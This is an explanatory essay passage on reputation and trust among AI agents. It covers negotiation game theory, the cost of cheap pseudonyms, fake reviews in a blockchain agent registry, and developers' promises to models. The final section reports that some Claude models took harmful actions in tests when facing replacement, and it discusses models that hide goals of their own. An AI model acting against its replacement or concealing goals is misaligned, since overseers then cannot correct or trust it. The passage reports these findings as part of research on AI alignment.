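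An agent can also profit from a reputation for toughness. Suppose two companies use agents to divide a surplus, and each can choose a flexible agent or one that always insists on 60 per cent. Two flexible agents split the surplus equally, a flexible agent gives in to a stubborn one, and two stubborn agents never agree. If each company can test the other's agent before negotiating, it can learn whether that agent is stubborn without a long war of attrition.

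Against a flexible agent, a stubborn agent earns 0.6 and another flexible agent earns 0.5. In the equilibrium where companies randomise, each chooses a stubborn agent a fifth of the time. Both then average 0.48, and 4 per cent of negotiations fail. Both companies therefore do slightly worse when they can prove that an agent is committed than they would if stubborn agents were impossible.

### When a new identity costs nothing

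An agent's operator can abandon a bad record by opening a new account, as the plumbing firms did by changing their names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss caused by the resulting distrust of newcomers.

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheats and cooperate with everyone else, but if new names are free, a cheater can come back as a newcomer.

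If players instead agree to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats, cooperation will collapse in a large population, because somebody will soon defect by mistake or out of malice.

A more robust solution makes newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. This costs the newcomer 2 and gains the established player 1. On average, an established name is therefore worth q(2 − α) more per period than a new one. Cheating gains 1 today, and a cheat has a 1 − α chance of still being there next period to pay dues again. If mistakes are rare, cheating does not pay as long as

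(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players must exploit newcomers at least 58 per cent of the time to deter cheating. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. This comes to 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. If a quarter leave, as might happen with agents created for short jobs, the figures are 76 per cent and 0.86. When more than about 38 per cent leave, even exploiting every newcomer is not enough to deter cheating.

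Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium can do much better than one in which established players exploit newcomers. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make it unprofitable to cheat and start again under a new name. Exploiting newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because the established players gain part of what the newcomers lose.

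An entry fee would let people trust newcomers, but a single fee rarely works for everyone. If a tenth of the players leave each period and rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do, the fee has to be about 111 to deter a rich player from cheating, but a poor player expects to earn only 10 in total. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a large company's agents from cheating could exclude a small company's agents.

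Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given market. The issuer checks who the person is, but encryption prevents it from learning which identifier they use. This is harder for AI agents because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, proofs that someone is a unique human do not work for agents that anyone can copy at almost no cost. The paper suggests tying an agent's identity to its operator, a fingerprint of its model, or money the operator could lose.

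### Registries of agents

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording agents and their reputations on public blockchains, came into use in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
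| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback after removing the flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and use it to rate them. When good reviews cost less than a cent, good and bad agents can both have them, so a buyer learns almost nothing from them. Competitors can post bad reviews just as cheaply. The share of fake reviewers is estimated from patterns of coordinated behaviour, but Xiong and colleagues also found that few reviews referred to a verifiable transaction.

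Requiring proof of payment would help, though an owner could still pay their own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee. *AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage by having agents cap how much they trust each other. A buyer then pays a stranger only as much as the chain of trust between them allows. If a cheat creates a thousand accounts that vouch for each other, honest agents still won't risk more on any of them.

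Owners can also sell a registered identity along with its record, much as owners sell names in Tadelis's models. Buyers can see an official transfer on the blockchain. But an owner could instead sell the account's password privately, and buyers wouldn't see that the owner had changed.

### Promises made to models

People may also want a model to trust them. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers models that turn out to have goals of their own. A developer might offer such a model something it wants in return for disclosing those goals or helping with safety work, but the offer is useful only if the model believes it.

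Here the developer is the long-run player, and each model resembles a customer who sees only part of the developer's history. The developer also controls most of what the model sees, including any evidence that it kept earlier promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to models when testing them. If 99 of every 100 offers are tests and the model cannot tell them apart from the real one, it should give each offer a 1 per cent chance of being genuine.

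Finnveden therefore proposes that companies state publicly when they intend to be honest with their models. *Being honest with AIs* accepts that companies may still need to give models false information on some subjects. A company could tell a model that some of what it has seen on those subjects is false, without saying which parts. This would keep much of the value of the false information, and the company's offers could still be credible.

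Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, as Haggstrom reports in *On model weight preservation*. The company also interviews models about their retirement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason for its commitments, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

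Later models can learn about Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights from their training data, so a track record is possible in principle. But storing weights is cheap, so keeping this promise is weak evidence that the company would keep more expensive ones. Outsiders also cannot easily check that the weights still exist. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* mentions a hope of making past models publicly available again, which would cost more and let anyone see that the company had kept the weights.
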